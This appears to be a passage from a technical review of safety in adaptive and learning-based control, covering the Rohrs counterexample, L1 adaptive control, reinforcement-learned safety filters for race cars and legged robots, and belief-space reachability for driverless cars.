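Here γ sets the speed of adaptation. If the output is too high while the command is positive, for example, k_r falls. Now let a and b be the distances of k_y and k_r from their ideal values, and define

W = e²/2 + (a² + b²)/γ

The error obeys de/dt = −3e + 2(a·y + b·r). The terms containing a and b cancel in dW/dt, leaving dW/dt = −3e². W therefore never grows, so the gains stay bounded, and the tracking error decays to zero for a bounded command. This holds for any starting gains and any speed of adaptation, but it does not guarantee that the gains reach their ideal values.

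The cancellation depends on the machine being exactly the kind of system the designer assumed. In *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983) identified the restrictive assumption common to these proofs, which is that the designer knows the machine's relative degree, roughly the number of delaying stages between its input and output. The proofs use this to ensure that the modeled part of the loop never delays a sine wave by more than a quarter of a cycle, or 90 degrees. Real machines always have further fast dynamics, such as a flexing wing or a valve that takes time to open, which add delay at high frequencies. The proofs also leave out persistent disturbances.

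### The counterexample

Rohrs and colleagues took the machine in the example above and added a pair of fast, well-damped modes that the designer had neglected. In the notation of transfer functions, where s stands for differentiation, the plant became

2/(s + 1) × 229/(s² + 30s + 229)

The neglected part settles about 15 times faster than the modelled part, so most engineers would consider the omission small. The gains started at k_y = −0.65 and k_r = 1.14, where the loop is stable, and γ was 1. The main runs differed only in the command and in a disturbance added to the measured output.

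| Command | Disturbance | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 + 1.85 sin 16.1t | none | unstable |
| 0.3 + 2.0 sin 8t | none | settles |
| 2.0 | 0.5 sin 16.1t | unstable |
| 2.0 | 0.5 sin 8t | gain drifts, then unstable |
| 0 | 3.0 (constant) | gain drifts, then unstable |

At 16.1 radians per second, the frequency in the top row, the real plant delays a sine wave by half a cycle, which inverts it. At the start of that run, the oscillating part of the plant's output has an amplitude of about 0.13 and moves against the command, while the model's output is larger and moves partly with the command. Averaged over a cycle, the adaptation law therefore raises k_r by about 0.18 per second. This would bring the output closer to the model's on the plant the designer had in mind, but on the real plant it enlarges the inverted response, so the error grows and k_r rises faster. Eventually the loop through the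 adaptation law amplifies its own oscillation and the system diverges. When this amplification begins, both gains are still well inside the range in which a fixed controller would be stable, so an analyst who checked the gains one instant at a time would have found no problem.

At 8 radians per second, the delay is 133 degrees, which also violates the proof's assumption, but stronger feedback shortens the delay, and the gains settled in the simulation. At 16.1 radians per second, the output stays exactly inverted as the feedback gets stronger, until the loop fails.

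The run with a constant command and a disturbance at 16.1 radians per second fails by the same mechanism as the top row. The last two runs in the table fail differently, because their gains slowly drift. A constant command of 2.0 tests only whether the steady output is right, and it is right for every pair of gains (k_y, k_r) with k_r = 0.5 − k_y, such as (−1, 1.5) and (−10, 10.5). A disturbance that leaves an oscillation of amplitude A in the measured output appears in both y and e, so their product has an average of A²/2, which is always positive. This pushes k_y steadily down, and k_r follows, while the output appears to have settled. The drift would be harmless on the designer's plant, which is stable under any amount of negative feedback. With the neglected modes, the loop becomes unstable once k_y falls below about −17.

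Rohrs and colleagues found that the time to instability varies inversely with the square of the disturbance that remains in the output. A disturbance one tenth the size would take a hundred times as long to cause instability, possibly longer than a flight. They still concluded that these algorithms could not be used with confidence in practice, because every machine has neglected dynamics and disturbances. The journal version, Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985), came with a commentary by the control theorist Karl Åström and an editor's note about the years of discussion it had caused.

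### Repairs

A dead zone stops the adaptation whenever the tracking error is smaller than a threshold. If the threshold is larger than any error that disturbances can cause, the slow drift stops. The designer must know how large disturbances can be, and the controller no longer corrects real errors below the threshold.

Parameter projection keeps each gain within limits fixed in advance. When the adaptation law would push a gain past its limit, the controller discards that part of the change. In the example, a lower limit of −10 on k_y would stop the drift well short of −17. But the designer has to know that −10 is safe and that good gains lie inside the limits, which takes some knowledge of the dynamics that the model left out. The limits alone also don't rule out the failure in the top row of the table, where the gains were still in the stable range. In *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using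 Adaptive Control*, Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues prove that adaptive control with a smooth form of projection is robust to neglected dynamics, for linear systems whose states the controller can measure. The thesis *Robust adaptive control in the presence of unmodeled dynamics* describes usable stability margins as a problem left open since the 1980s and offers a solution for the same class of systems. Many aircraft behave approximately linearly near one flight condition, but an X-15 did not behave that way while leaving a spin.

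Persistent excitation means that the command keeps varying in enough ways for the data to determine every gain, so k_y and k_r can no longer drift together. However, the machine must keep moving in ways its task does not need, which passengers may dislike and which wears out actuators. The variation must also stay at frequencies where the model is accurate. The command in the top row of the table was a constant plus a sine wave, which is enough to determine two gains. It was therefore persistently exciting by the usual definition, but it still made the system unstable.

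### L1 adaptive control

Rohrs and colleagues reported that filtering the measured output or the tracking error did not remove the instability. L1 adaptive control, associated with Naira Hovakimyan of the University of Illinois, instead filters the controller's correction before it reaches the actuators. The controller estimates disturbances and modelling errors very quickly, but a low-pass filter lets slow corrections through and weakens fast ones. In her lecture, Hovakimyan describes this as separating adaptation from robustness, because the designer can speed up the estimate without making the control input faster. The name comes from the mathematical norm in the condition that the filter has to meet.

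In the counterexample, a filter with a bandwidth of 3 radians per second would reduce corrections at 16.1 radians per second to less than a fifth of their size. It would also add delay and leave disturbances faster than the filter largely uncorrected. The designer still has to know roughly the frequency at which the neglected dynamics begin.

Critics, among them the control theorist Romeo Ortega, object that L1 control is hardly adaptive at all. The simplest version bears them out. Let σ stand for everything unknown, so that the machine obeys dx/dt = −3x + 2(u + σ). The controller runs a copy of this equation with an estimate of σ in place of the true value, and changes the estimate at a rate of −γ times the difference between the copy's state and the machine's. Working through the two equations, the estimate turns out to be

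2γ/(s² + 3s + 2γ) × σ

which is the true σ passed through a fixed filter. Nothing in this formula depends on what the machine has experienced, so the whole controller is an ordinary linear one with fixed settings. More elaborate versions estimate separate parameters and are not linear, but the critics argue that with very fast adaptation they come close to the same thing.

The criticism partly helps a safety analysis, because engineers know how to check the margins of a fixed linear controller. But it also means that success with L1 control is weaker evidence than it appears to be about systems that accumulate knowledge and act on it later.

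### Flight tests

L1 control has a substantial flight record. In one test based on the Rohrs counterexample, engineers flew an L1 controller on a small unmanned aircraft while software injected the kind of neglected dynamics that had destabilised the earlier algorithms. The aircraft stayed stable and behaved predictably. The test was more demanding than a calm flight, although the team chose which dynamics to inject. Hovakimyan's lecture also covers flights of piloted aircraft.

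The most recent flights, in 2026, use small quadrotors, and more of them adapt a dynamics model than adapt controller gains. The flights described earlier, with the wind-estimating barrier filter and the quadrotor that learned to fly faster, show that fast adaptation can work on real hardware. But these flights are short, and slow drift of the kind Rohrs and colleagues found might not appear within a few minutes. A more informative test would run for hours on a steady, undemanding task with a small persistent disturbance, and record the adapted parameters as well as the tracking error.

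### From a few gains to a neural policy

The MH-96 changed one gain per axis, and the controller in the counterexample changed two gains. The equations for both fit on a page, and the counterexample specifies its neglected dynamics exactly, so it is possible to calculate that the gain k_y must stay above about −17. Nobody can calculate a comparable threshold for a neural policy with millions of weights, so projection has no obvious limits to enforce. Adaptive barrier functions, which update a safety filter along with its model, also need bounds on the model's uncertainty.

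The drift problem probably gets worse as the learning system gets larger. In the counterexample, the gains had one direction in which they could move without changing the steady output. A large network usually has many directions in which its weights can change without affecting performance on the data it is currently collecting, so good results on routine work do not show how the weights have changed. A robot that retrains on data from its own uneventful shifts is in a similar position to the controller with a constant command.

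The fast instability, in which the MH-96 went from a recovered spin to a limit cycle in seven seconds, carries over less directly. It needs an adaptation law that acts while the machine is moving, so it could affect a policy that updates its weights in flight. A fleet that retrains its policy centrally and installs the new weights between missions cannot fall into a 16-radian-per-second oscillation through its learning rule. Its feedback loop is slower, because each policy determines the data that trains the next one, and engineers have time to test for trouble between versions.

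## Computing safety values with reinforcement learning, and what is lost

A safety filter for a walking robot needs a safety value function over 30 to 50 state variables, far more than exact methods can handle. Reinforcement learning already trains controllers for systems with that many variables, so researchers also use it to approximate the value function. They had to adapt it because standard reinforcement learning adds up rewards over a trajectory, whereas safety depends on the trajectory's worst moment.

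### Average cost and the worst moment

The standard way to add safety to reinforcement learning is a constrained Markov decision process. In a Markov decision process, the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state and action. The constrained version also requires the policy to keep an expected cost within a budget:

maximise E[Σ γⁱ r(xᵢ, uᵢ)]  subject to  E[Σ γⁱ c(xᵢ, uᵢ)] ≤ C

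Here r is the task reward, c is the cost (for example, 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise), and C is the budget.

Suppose a delivery robot passes a pedestrian 100 times in simulation. In 99 passes, its closest distance is 1 m. In the other, it runs the pedestrian over, and the simulator records a margin of −0.5 m. The smallest margins from the 100 passes average 0.985 m. The expected cost is 0.01 collisions per pass, so the policy meets a budget of 0.02, but it violates a constraint that the margin g(x) be zero or more at every step of every trajectory.

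Discounting weakens the budget further. At γ = 0.99, a collision at step 500 counts 0.0066 times as much as one at the start, so a policy can meet the budget by colliding later. Setting the budget to zero fixes this in theory. Hsu and colleagues note in their review of safety filters that a limit on the probability of failure becomes a worst-case guarantee when the limit is zero and every disturbance within the bound can occur. But a learning algorithm estimates the expected cost from sampled runs, and 1,000 runs without a collision are still compatible with a failure rate of about 0.3%.

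An expected-cost limit can suit a robot vacuum cleaner, whose failures are mostly minor. For machines that can kill, *Gameplay Filters* (Nguyen, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) argues for the standard that engineers apply to lifts, which must carry every load up to the rated limit, not just 95% of them.

A sum can represent safety exactly if only time spent in the failure set counts, because safe stretches then cannot offset a failure. *Formalizing the Relationship between Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses an accumulated cost of this kind. It proves that the resulting value is negative exactly at the states from which the system reaches a given region, and checks the learned values on one classical benchmark. Larger problems are likely to be harder, because a trajectory that barely enters the failure set adds almost nothing to the sum, and a neural network could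 easily mistake it for a near miss. Most work on learned safety filters instead keeps the minimum over time and changes the learning rule.

### Why grids stop at six or seven dimensions

The exact method stores V on a grid that becomes many times larger with every extra state variable. *ISAACS* (Hsu, Nguyen and Fisac, 2022) solves the Isaacs equation on such a grid for a simulated race car with five state variables (two for position and one each for speed, heading and steering angle). The grid has about 91 million points, an average of 39 per axis, and takes up 0.7 GB. At the same resolution, a sixth variable would raise this to 27 GB and a seventh to more than 1,000 GB. A drone needs 12 variables, so its grid would take up nearly 100 billion GB.

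A coarser grid makes room for one more dimension at most. With 20 points per axis, a grid over seven variables would take about 10 GB, but it could miss a narrow gap between two obstacles. Computing time also grows with the number of grid points, because each sweep searches over control inputs and disturbances at every point. A neural network avoids the grid by storing V in its weights. The learned policies and value function for the race car have 69,634 parameters and take up 284 KB.

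### A discounted equation for the worst moment

Without disturbances, the Isaacs equation becomes

V(x) = min{ g(x), max over u of V(f(x, u)) }

A learning algorithm starts with an arbitrary guess for V and repeatedly replaces it with the right-hand side of the equation. This can fail because the equation has false solutions. Suppose no state has a margin below −1, and the guess is −5 everywhere. The right-hand side is then also −5 everywhere, so the guess never changes. The same happens with a guess of −7. The grid method avoids this by starting from V = g, but a neural network starts from random weights.

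Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Analysis and Reinforcement Learning*, solved the problem with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. Imagine that the trajectory may end at any step, with probability 1 − γ. If it ends, its score is the current margin, g(x). If it continues, its score is the smaller of the current margin and the best value available from the next state. The expected score is

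V(x) = (1 − γ)·g(x) + γ·min{ g(x), max over u of V(f(x, u)) }

This is the discounted safety Bellman equation. Its right-hand side is a contraction, so it brings any two guesses closer together by at least a fixed factor. If two guesses differ by at most δ at every state, their best next values also differ by at most δ, and taking the minimum of each with the same g(x) cannot widen the difference. Multiplying by γ shrinks it to at most γδ, and the (1 − γ)·g(x) terms are identical, so they cancel. After n updates the guesses differ by at most γⁿδ, so all of them approach the same solution. At γ = 0.99, the difference at least halves every 69 updates. The argument also holds with a worst-case disturbance, because taking a minimum over d cannot widen the difference either.

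In *A Minimum Discounted Reward Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Computing Reachable Sets*, Akametalu, Ghosh and colleagues obtain a contraction from a related formula. Fisac and colleagues' version fits easily into standard learning algorithms and worked on systems with up to 18 state variables.

The discount also makes the result optimistic. The true value of a state is never higher than its current margin, because the worst moment of a trajectory cannot be better than the present one. The discounted equation mixes in some of the current margin, which can only raise the value. For example, suppose a state has a margin of 1 now and an unavoidable margin of −0.5 from the next step onward. Its true value is −0.5. At γ = 0.5, the equation gives 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−0.5) = 0.25, which wrongly classifies the state as safe. At γ = 0.9, it gives 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−0.5) = −0.35, which has the correct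 sign.

A distant failure can be missed even with a high discount factor. If the margin stays at 1 until an unavoidable failure n steps away, where it drops to −0.5, the discounted value is 1 − 1.5γⁿ. This value is positive, so the state is wrongly classed as safe, when the failure is at least four steps away at γ = 0.9 or at least 41 steps away at γ = 0.99. At ten steps per second, 41 steps is about four seconds.

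The braking car from the earlier sections needs 50 m to stop from 20 m/s on a wet road. With ten steps per second and γ = 0.99, the discounted value stays positive down to a gap of 42.4 m, but a car that starts to brake there hits the obstacle at about 7.8 m/s. With γ = 0.999, the value stays positive down to 49.2 m, much closer to the true stopping distance.

When a neural network stores the values, raising γ can make their errors larger. Suppose each update leaves an error of up to ε. Each later update shrinks that error by a factor of γ but adds up to ε more, so the total can reach ε(1 + γ + γ² + …) = ε/(1 − γ). An error of 1 cm per update can therefore grow to 1 m at γ = 0.99 and to 10 m at γ = 0.999. These are upper limits, and actual errors may be much smaller, but the learning rule alone doesn't guarantee that.

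A different objective reverses the direction of the discounting error. *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues, 2021) requires the system to reach a target region, such as standing still, without failing on the way. A trajectory that ends before reaching the target counts against the state it started from, so discounting lowers that state's value. The paper proves that the exact solution includes only states from which the task is possible, and that it approaches the set of all such states as γ approaches 1. This removes the optimism from discounting, but not the errors from the neural network.

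### ISAACS: training a controller against an adversary

The equation of Fisac and colleagues assumes a perfect model of the machine. ISAACS adds a disturbance that tries to cause a failure:

V(x) = (1 − γ)·g(x) + γ·max over u of min over d of min{ g(x), V(f(x, u, d)) }

Three neural networks learn together in a simulator. The controller chooses u, the adversary chooses d within a fixed bound, and the critic estimates the value of each combination of state, control input and disturbance. In the race car experiment, training went as follows:

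1. The controller first learned to drive safely without disturbances. The adversary then learned to make this fixed controller fail.
2. In each 20-second episode, the current controller played against an adversary drawn from a leaderboard of past ones, with the more successful adversaries more likely to appear.
3. After each step, the algorithm adjusted the critic towards the right-hand side of the equation. It adjusted the adversary to lower the critic's estimate and the controller to raise it.
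4. The controller changed less often than the adversary. This gave the adversary time to respond to each new controller, as the order of max and min in the equation requires.
5. From time to time, the controllers and adversaries on the leaderboard all played each other, and the least successful dropped out.

The leaderboard is there because each network could otherwise learn to beat only its latest opponent and forget how to handle earlier ones.

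If training reached the exact solution with γ close to 1, the critic would give the largest safe set and the controller would be the best fallback policy. A controller that survives the worst disturbance also survives every other disturbance within the bound. But there is no proof that ISAACS reaches this solution. *MAGICS* (2024) describes convergence as an outstanding challenge for this kind of training and proves that a modified algorithm converges locally, meaning that training settles at a suitable equilibrium if it starts near one. Such an equilibrium can still pair a mediocre controller with a mediocre adversary.

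The race car problem was small enough to solve on a grid, so Hsu, Nguyen and Fisac could compare the learned networks with the grid solution. The critic had a false-safe rate of 1.4% and a false-unsafe rate of 20.4%, so most of its mistakes were cautious, even though discounting is optimistic. Against the worst-case disturbance from the grid, the learned controller failed from 10.4% of the states that were truly safe. Simulations against the learned adversary wrongly classified as safe 12% of the states from which the controller failed in the true worst case.

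They then tested four filters from 395 starting states, again with the worst-case disturbance from the grid:

| How the filter checks an action | Safe runs |
|---|---|
| Sign of the critic's value | 94% |
| Critic's value above 0.05 | 100% |
| One simulated run against the learned adversary | 99% |
| All disturbances within the bound, 50 steps ahead | 100% |

Only the method in the last row comes with a proof. It uses the learned controller to propose an escape path, adds a simple tracking controller to follow that path, and computes a region containing every position the disturbances could push the car to. If the region stays clear of the failure set, the filter allows the action. The guarantee holds even if the learned controller is poor, but the filter then finds fewer acceptable escape paths and intervenes more often. The proof covers only the steps the filter has checked, unless every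 possible path also ends in a region already known to be safe, as in a predictive filter.

Hsu, Nguyen and Fisac chose the 395 starting states so that the task policy alone would crash and the learned controller would survive. The test therefore measures how well each filter protects a car that the learned controller can save, and the 100% scores do not cover the safe states from which that controller failed. The threshold of 0.05 also had to be tuned by hand, which is harder when there is no exact solution to compare against.

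### The gameplay filter on a walking robot

Nguyen and colleagues applied the method to four-legged robots, using a simulation with 36 state variables and 12 control inputs. The robot failed if any part other than a foot touched the ground. During training, the adversary could pull on the robot's body with up to 50 N of force. The learned controller was meant to reach a stable stance, so the training used the reach-avoid objective.

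During operation, the filter runs a short simulation of each proposed action, in which the robot takes the action and then follows the fallback policy while the learned adversary attacks it. The filter accepts the action only if the simulated robot reaches a stable stance without falling. This takes much less computation than checking all disturbances, but it tests only the attack that the adversary learned.

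In simulation, the filter prevented every fall even when it looked only ten steps ahead, because it rejected any action from which it could not find a way to reach a stable stance within those steps. A filter that only checked for falls within the ten steps did worse than no filter, because it missed falls that happened just afterwards.

Experiments on a Ghost Robotics Spirit S40 compared the gameplay filter, a filter based on the critic's value, and the task policy alone, with ten runs each.

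| Test | Gameplay filter | Critic filter | No filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs without a fall, with tugging | 7 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Tugs withstood | 53 of 56 | 22 of 28 | 6 of 16 |
| Runs without a fall, on irregular ground | 10 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 |

With the gameplay filter on, the weakest tug that made the robot fall peaked at 52.7 N, just above the training limit. The filter's ten successful runs on irregular ground are encouraging because training had not included such ground. However, these runs took 41.2 seconds on average, compared with 16.4 for successful runs without a filter. Nguyen and colleagues caution that they could not reproduce identical conditions for each method. On a second robot, the Unitree Go2, the filter succeeded in eight of ten runs and the manufacturer's walking controller in seven, a difference too small to rank them.

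In a harder test, run in simulation, the researchers trained a new adversary to exploit each control method's weaknesses, then played 1,000 games from the same starting states. The gameplay filter kept the robot safe in 84% of games with random disturbances, but in only 3% of games against the adversary trained against it.

The learned controller, acting alone from the start, survived the same adversary in 17% of games, so at least some of the filter's losses came from states that its own controller could have handled. Other starting states may have been impossible for any controller to survive. The filter most likely lost the avoidable games because its simulated matches used a weaker adversary, so it let the task policy take the robot into positions from which the controller could no longer recover. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the method should not be relied on alone in a system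 whose failure would be catastrophic.

### Where learned safety values go wrong

Errors in the critic matter most at the boundary of the safe set, where V is close to zero and a small error changes its sign. Training minimises the average squared error but does not limit the largest error. A low error rate over all states can also understate the risk, because a task policy that keeps steering towards an obstacle repeatedly returns the system to the boundary. The race car's critic had a false-safe rate of 1.4%, yet 6% of runs failed when the filter relied on the critic's sign.

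The search for the best action adds an upward bias, since it tends to pick actions whose values the critic has overestimated. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) counters this by training two critics and using the lower estimate. A safety threshold above zero also helps if it exceeds the largest error that matters, but nobody knows that error for a robot with 36 state variables. Calibration on test data can address this problem statistically, under conditions that a later section examines.

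An adversary weaker than the worst case makes states look safer than they are. A weak controller makes them look less safe, because the robot loses simulated matches that a better controller would win, and the filter then intervenes too early. A weak adversary is therefore more dangerous than a weak controller.

Random disturbances are a poor substitute for a learned adversary. If the worst push has all six of its components in the most extreme tenth of their ranges, only one random sample in a million will come close. In pulling tests on the S40, a controller trained with random disturbances withstood 43 to 72 N, depending on the direction, while one trained against an adversary withstood at least 100 N in every direction.

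Even a perfect solution guarantees safety only if the real machine differs from the simulator by no more than the disturbance bound allows. *Modeling Latent Disturbances* replaces the hand-built simulator with a world model, a neural network trained on data to predict what happens next. Training stops an imagined trajectory when it enters a region that the data do not support, so the filter does not learn from the least reliable predictions. The world model stays fixed while the filter trains. If a robot later updates its dynamics model, the safety values still refer to the old one.

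The filter can also make errors when the critic is exactly right, because V describes what the best possible policy could achieve, and the filter has to fall back on the policy it has. The race car's controller failed from about one in ten truly safe states, so a perfect critic would have approved states from which this controller would crash. The filter needs the value of its own fallback policy, which a simulated match estimates directly.

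### Proving properties of trained policies

If we could prove that the trained network is safe, we would not have to trust the training. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, find that the most mature tools check one decision at a time. In their example, a robot has an obstacle directly ahead, and the tool tries to prove that the network will not choose to go forward for any sensor reading within a given noise range.

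Such a proof gives little information about what happens over several steps. A car's policy might provably brake whenever an obstacle is within 25 m, which is enough distance to stop from 20 m/s on the dry road but much too little on the wet one. To find this error, an analyst has to combine the policy with the car's dynamics and follow all possible trajectories. Methods that do so usually enclose the possible states in a simple shape at each step, and the shapes become less accurate as the number of steps grows. Marzari and colleagues name scalability as the main obstacle and note that the field has no standard benchmarks for these multi-step checks.

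Even a single decision can take a long time to check completely. For a small aircraft collision-avoidance network, an exact method took 6,352 seconds to map all the inputs that lead to an unsafe output. An approximate method found 90.5% of them in 0.3 seconds, with an error of 0.06%. The faster method is useful for finding faults and choosing new training data, but the 9.5% it missed could include the case that causes an accident. Policies with memory are even harder to check because their decisions depend on everything they have observed.

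In *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) observe that the complexity of learned robot policies makes them capable but also hard to trust. They distinguish verification from falsification, which searches for a counterexample and proves nothing if it finds none. The specialised adversaries of Nguyen and colleagues are a form of falsification. Their success against the gameplay filter proves that the filter has weaknesses in simulation, but failure would not have proved it safe.

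A learned value function can support a proof even if it differs from V, as long as it meets the conditions for a control barrier function under every disturbance within the bound. The analyst then only has to check a single step instead of all future time, but has to check it for every state that the function marks as safe.

Marzari and colleagues describe recent work on checking learned barrier functions in this way, and point out that it still requires verification, but of another neural network.

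## Analysing physical state and belief together

The most direct way to include learning in a safety analysis is to treat the robot's belief as part of its state. The joint state then contains the belief and the positions and speeds of everything involved, and the dynamics model includes the rule for updating the belief after each observation. The analyst can still use the same mathematics, but every number needed to describe the belief adds a dimension to the problem.

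### How long a robot needs to learn a driver's intention

*A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Framework for Predicting and Analyzing Human Motion* (2019) combines a person's position and the robot's belief in one reachability problem to predict where the person might go. *Analyzing Human Models that Adapt Online* (Bajcsy, Siththaranjan and colleagues, 2021) uses the same idea to calculate how fast a robot can learn. It treats the learning algorithm as a dynamical system whose state is the robot's current estimate and whose control input is the observed person's behaviour.

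Bajcsy and colleagues' main example is a driverless car turning left at a junction while another driver approaches, who may go straight on or turn left. The joint state is the driver's position and heading, plus the probability that the driver will go straight on. They work backwards from the states in which the car is 90% sure of the driver's goal to find the shortest and longest times the car could take to learn it. The shortest time assumes that the driver moves so as to help the car learn, and the longest assumes that the driver tries to prevent it. An obstructive driver with complete freedom could abandon the real goal, so they allow only actions that have a probability of at least 0.27 under the car's model of a driver with that goal. The longest time is therefore a worst case among fairly predictable drivers.

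A contingency planner guards against both manoeuvres up to a branching time, then commits to a plan for one of them. The longest learning time can serve directly as the branching time. If the planner branches before the car has identified the driver's intention, there may be no plan left that avoids both manoeuvres. In simulations where the car started with even odds, a branching time of about a third of a second, chosen by rule of thumb, led to an average smallest gap of −0.76 m, meaning the cars overlapped. With the longest learning time as the branching time, the average gap was 0.55 m. The car also finished 3.4 m from its goal on average, compared with 6.9 m for a car that guarded against both manoeuvres throughout. The gaps varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.77 m, and the results do not include a collision count, so the cars may still have collided in some of these runs.

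The shortest learning time is also useful because it is the least time a robot needs to notice that its model of a person is wrong. In a simulated bookshop, a robot expected a person to walk to the door. The minimum time it needed to become 90% sure that this model did not fit ranged from 0.9 to 2.7 seconds, depending on where the person started. At 0.6 m/s, the person would move unexpectedly for about 0.5 to 1.6 m in that time. Detection took longest in cramped corners, where every path around the furniture looked consistent with heading for the door. Bajcsy and colleagues also computed the path that would hide a person's goal for longest, which was a zigzag.

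In this analysis, the robot's actions do not affect what it learns. But a car that edges forward may make the other driver reveal whether they intend to yield. An analysis of such cases has to include the actions of both the car and the other driver.

### Belief in the Isaacs equation

*Deception Game*, the 2023 paper by Hu and colleagues, does so. The other agent has a hidden type, such as pedestrian or Segway rider, and each type has a known range of possible actions. Let A(x, b), the inferred range, contain the actions of every type to which the car currently gives at least the threshold probability. It depends on the physical state x and the belief b. The safety value function then satisfies

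V(x, b) = min{ g(x), max over u of min over a in A(x, b) of V(x′, b′) }

where u is the car's action, a is the other agent's action, x′ = f(x, u, a) is the next physical state, and b′ = L(b, y) is the belief after the observation y. The margin g still depends only on the physical state, since a collision is a collision whatever the car believed. The full version also considers the worst measurement noise and requires the car to reach a target.

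The belief enters the equation in two places. It determines which actions the other agent can take now. Through b′, it also determines which actions will be available later, including those of a type that is unlikely now but regains probability.

The example of the pedestrian and the Segway rider illustrates the effect. Let a be the person's velocity across the road in metres per second, which can range from −2 to 2 for a pedestrian and from −8 to 0 for a Segway rider. For each type, the car scores observations against a bell curve centred on the middle of the range, at 0 and −4 respectively. If both curves have a standard deviation of 2 m/s, each observation multiplies the odds that the person is a pedestrian rather than a Segway rider by e^(a+2).

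Suppose the car assigns a 90% probability to the person being on a Segway, and the threshold is 20%. The inferred range is −8 to 0, so the car need not allow for any movement in the positive direction. If the person then stands still for one step, the odds that they are a pedestrian rise by a factor of 7.4. This raises the probability from 10% to 45%, and movements of up to 2 m/s in the positive direction return to the range. A car that ignored the unlikely type might already have committed to passing on that side. The belief-space analysis keeps enough room because standing still was within the range, so the analysis already included the change in belief that would follow.

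Both the car and the person can gain by managing what the car learns about the person's type, as in Feldbaum's dual control but with an opponent added. Both pedestrians and Segway riders can move at −2 m/s, and the car's odds do not change at that speed, so a person who keeps to it does not reveal their type. In his 2026 follow-up, Hu found that a simulated adversary had learned to keep the car's belief close to even. Staying ambiguous puts the person at a disadvantage, because they have to avoid the fast movements that only a Segway rider can make. The car can increase that disadvantage. In one simulated trial, the adversary alternated between the two types' movements until the car steered left. To keep threatening the car, the adversary then had to move in a way that identified it as a pedestrian, and the car turned right and passed safely.

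### The guarantee and the inference hypothesis

If V is at least zero at the start, the car is guaranteed to have a policy that reaches its target and never fails, whatever the other agent does within the inferred range. This guarantee relies on the inference hypothesis, which requires that before each action the other agent takes, the car already assigns at least the threshold probability to some type that could take that action.

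The hypothesis is about what the car can observe, and the car's belief does not restrict what the person does. Hu and colleagues give the example of someone crossing a highway. The car may initially assign this a very low probability, but by the time the person steps onto the road, its observations should have raised that probability enough for the car to take it into account.

The hypothesis can fail even when the list of types and the update rule are both correct. In the calculation above, suppose the car starts at even odds. If the person stands still for one step, which a Segway rider can do, the Segway's probability falls to 12%. This is below the threshold, so the range of velocities shrinks to the pedestrian's, −2 to 2 m/s. If the person then sets off at −8 m/s, a single observation raises the Segway's probability to 98%. But if observations are a tenth of a second apart, the person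 has already moved 0.8 m when the analysis allowed for at most 0.2 m. Good inference limits how long such an error lasts, but the car may have needed the missing 0.6 m of clearance.

The designer sets the threshold. At zero, the car always guards against every type, so the hypothesis holds as long as the person belongs to one of the listed types. A higher threshold gives the car more freedom and makes violations more likely. Hu and colleagues suggest choosing the threshold by testing the inference on a large dataset. That would work better for ordinary pedestrians than for someone trying to deceive the car, because the dataset is unlikely to contain such behaviour.

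### Tests in 5, 18 and 200 dimensions

With simplified motion and only two types, the joint state has five dimensions, so Hu and colleagues could solve the equation accurately on a grid. The learning-aware policy never failed while people kept to the inferred range. When people made moves belonging to types with a probability as low as 5%, it failed in 3.3% of trials, compared with 3.7% for a contingency policy, which drops unlikely types without planning for their return, and 16.4% for a policy that considered only the most likely type. The learning-aware policy therefore lost most of its advantage over the contingency policy when people broke the inference hypothesis.

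The 18-dimensional study has more realistic motion and adds the person's nine possible destinations. Eleven of the dimensions describe the belief. Eighteen dimensions are far too many for a grid, so the policies came from adversarial reinforcement learning. Each policy faced four kinds of opponent, with 1,000 trials against each. The table gives the percentage of trials that ended in a collision or with the car off the road. The figure in brackets is the percentage that did not reach the target safely within ten seconds, which includes both these failures and time-outs.

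| Opponent | Most likely type only | Contingency | Guards against all types | Learning-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary kept within the inferred range | 40.7 (40.7) | 31.2 (39.5) | 22.3 (84.6) | 5.7 (5.9) |
| Same adversary, free to leave the range | 62.5 (62.5) | 51.3 (53.6) | 8.1 (84.4) | 36.4 (36.4) |
| Adversary trained without beliefs | 5.2 (5.2) | 1.5 (2.3) | 7.4 (81.2) | 1.0 (1.5) |
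| Person walking to a goal, with some noise | 10.3 (10.3) | 6.0 (14.5) | 5.2 (54.5) | 0.5 (0.7) |

The learning-aware policy was the safest against three of the four opponents, including the one most like an ordinary person. It was not the safest against the adversary that could violate the inference hypothesis, and designers who use the method have to accept that weakness.

The 22.3% in the top row arises partly because a neural network only approximates the exact worst-case policy. The starting states were also random, so some trials may have begun in states where no policy could guarantee safety against every type. Such states are more common for a policy that has to allow for more movements.

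Neither reason explains why the same policy failed in only 8.1% of trials when the adversary had more freedom. A perfect adversary would do at least as well with more freedom. The most likely explanation is that the adversary was far from perfect and that the restricted version happened to move in ways the network had not learned to handle. Leaving the road also counted as failure, and a policy that reacts strongly to every possible movement can swerve off it, as Hu and colleagues saw in two of their examples at a junction. The 22.3% failure rate is therefore evidence of how hard the cautious policy is to train, and gives little evidence about caution itself.

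In the 2026 follow-up, Hu reports task completion rates of 99.8% for the learning-aware filter and 37.6% for the filter without beliefs. The trials appear to be the same as those in the top row, because the failure rates match exactly and the completion rates match to within rounding if only time-outs count as incomplete. Under that definition, a crash within ten seconds counts as a completed task. The car reached its target safely and in time in 94.1% of trials with the learning-aware filter and 15.4% with the other filter.

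The 200-dimensional study uses the traffic predictor Motion Transformer in place of Bayesian inference. At each step, the analysis drops the network's predicted actions for the other car that have a probability below 5%, and allows the other driver to deviate from the remaining actions by up to 2 m/s² in acceleration and 0.1 radians in steering. Hu and colleagues tested the method at one junction from a recorded dataset and reported example scenarios but no failure rates.

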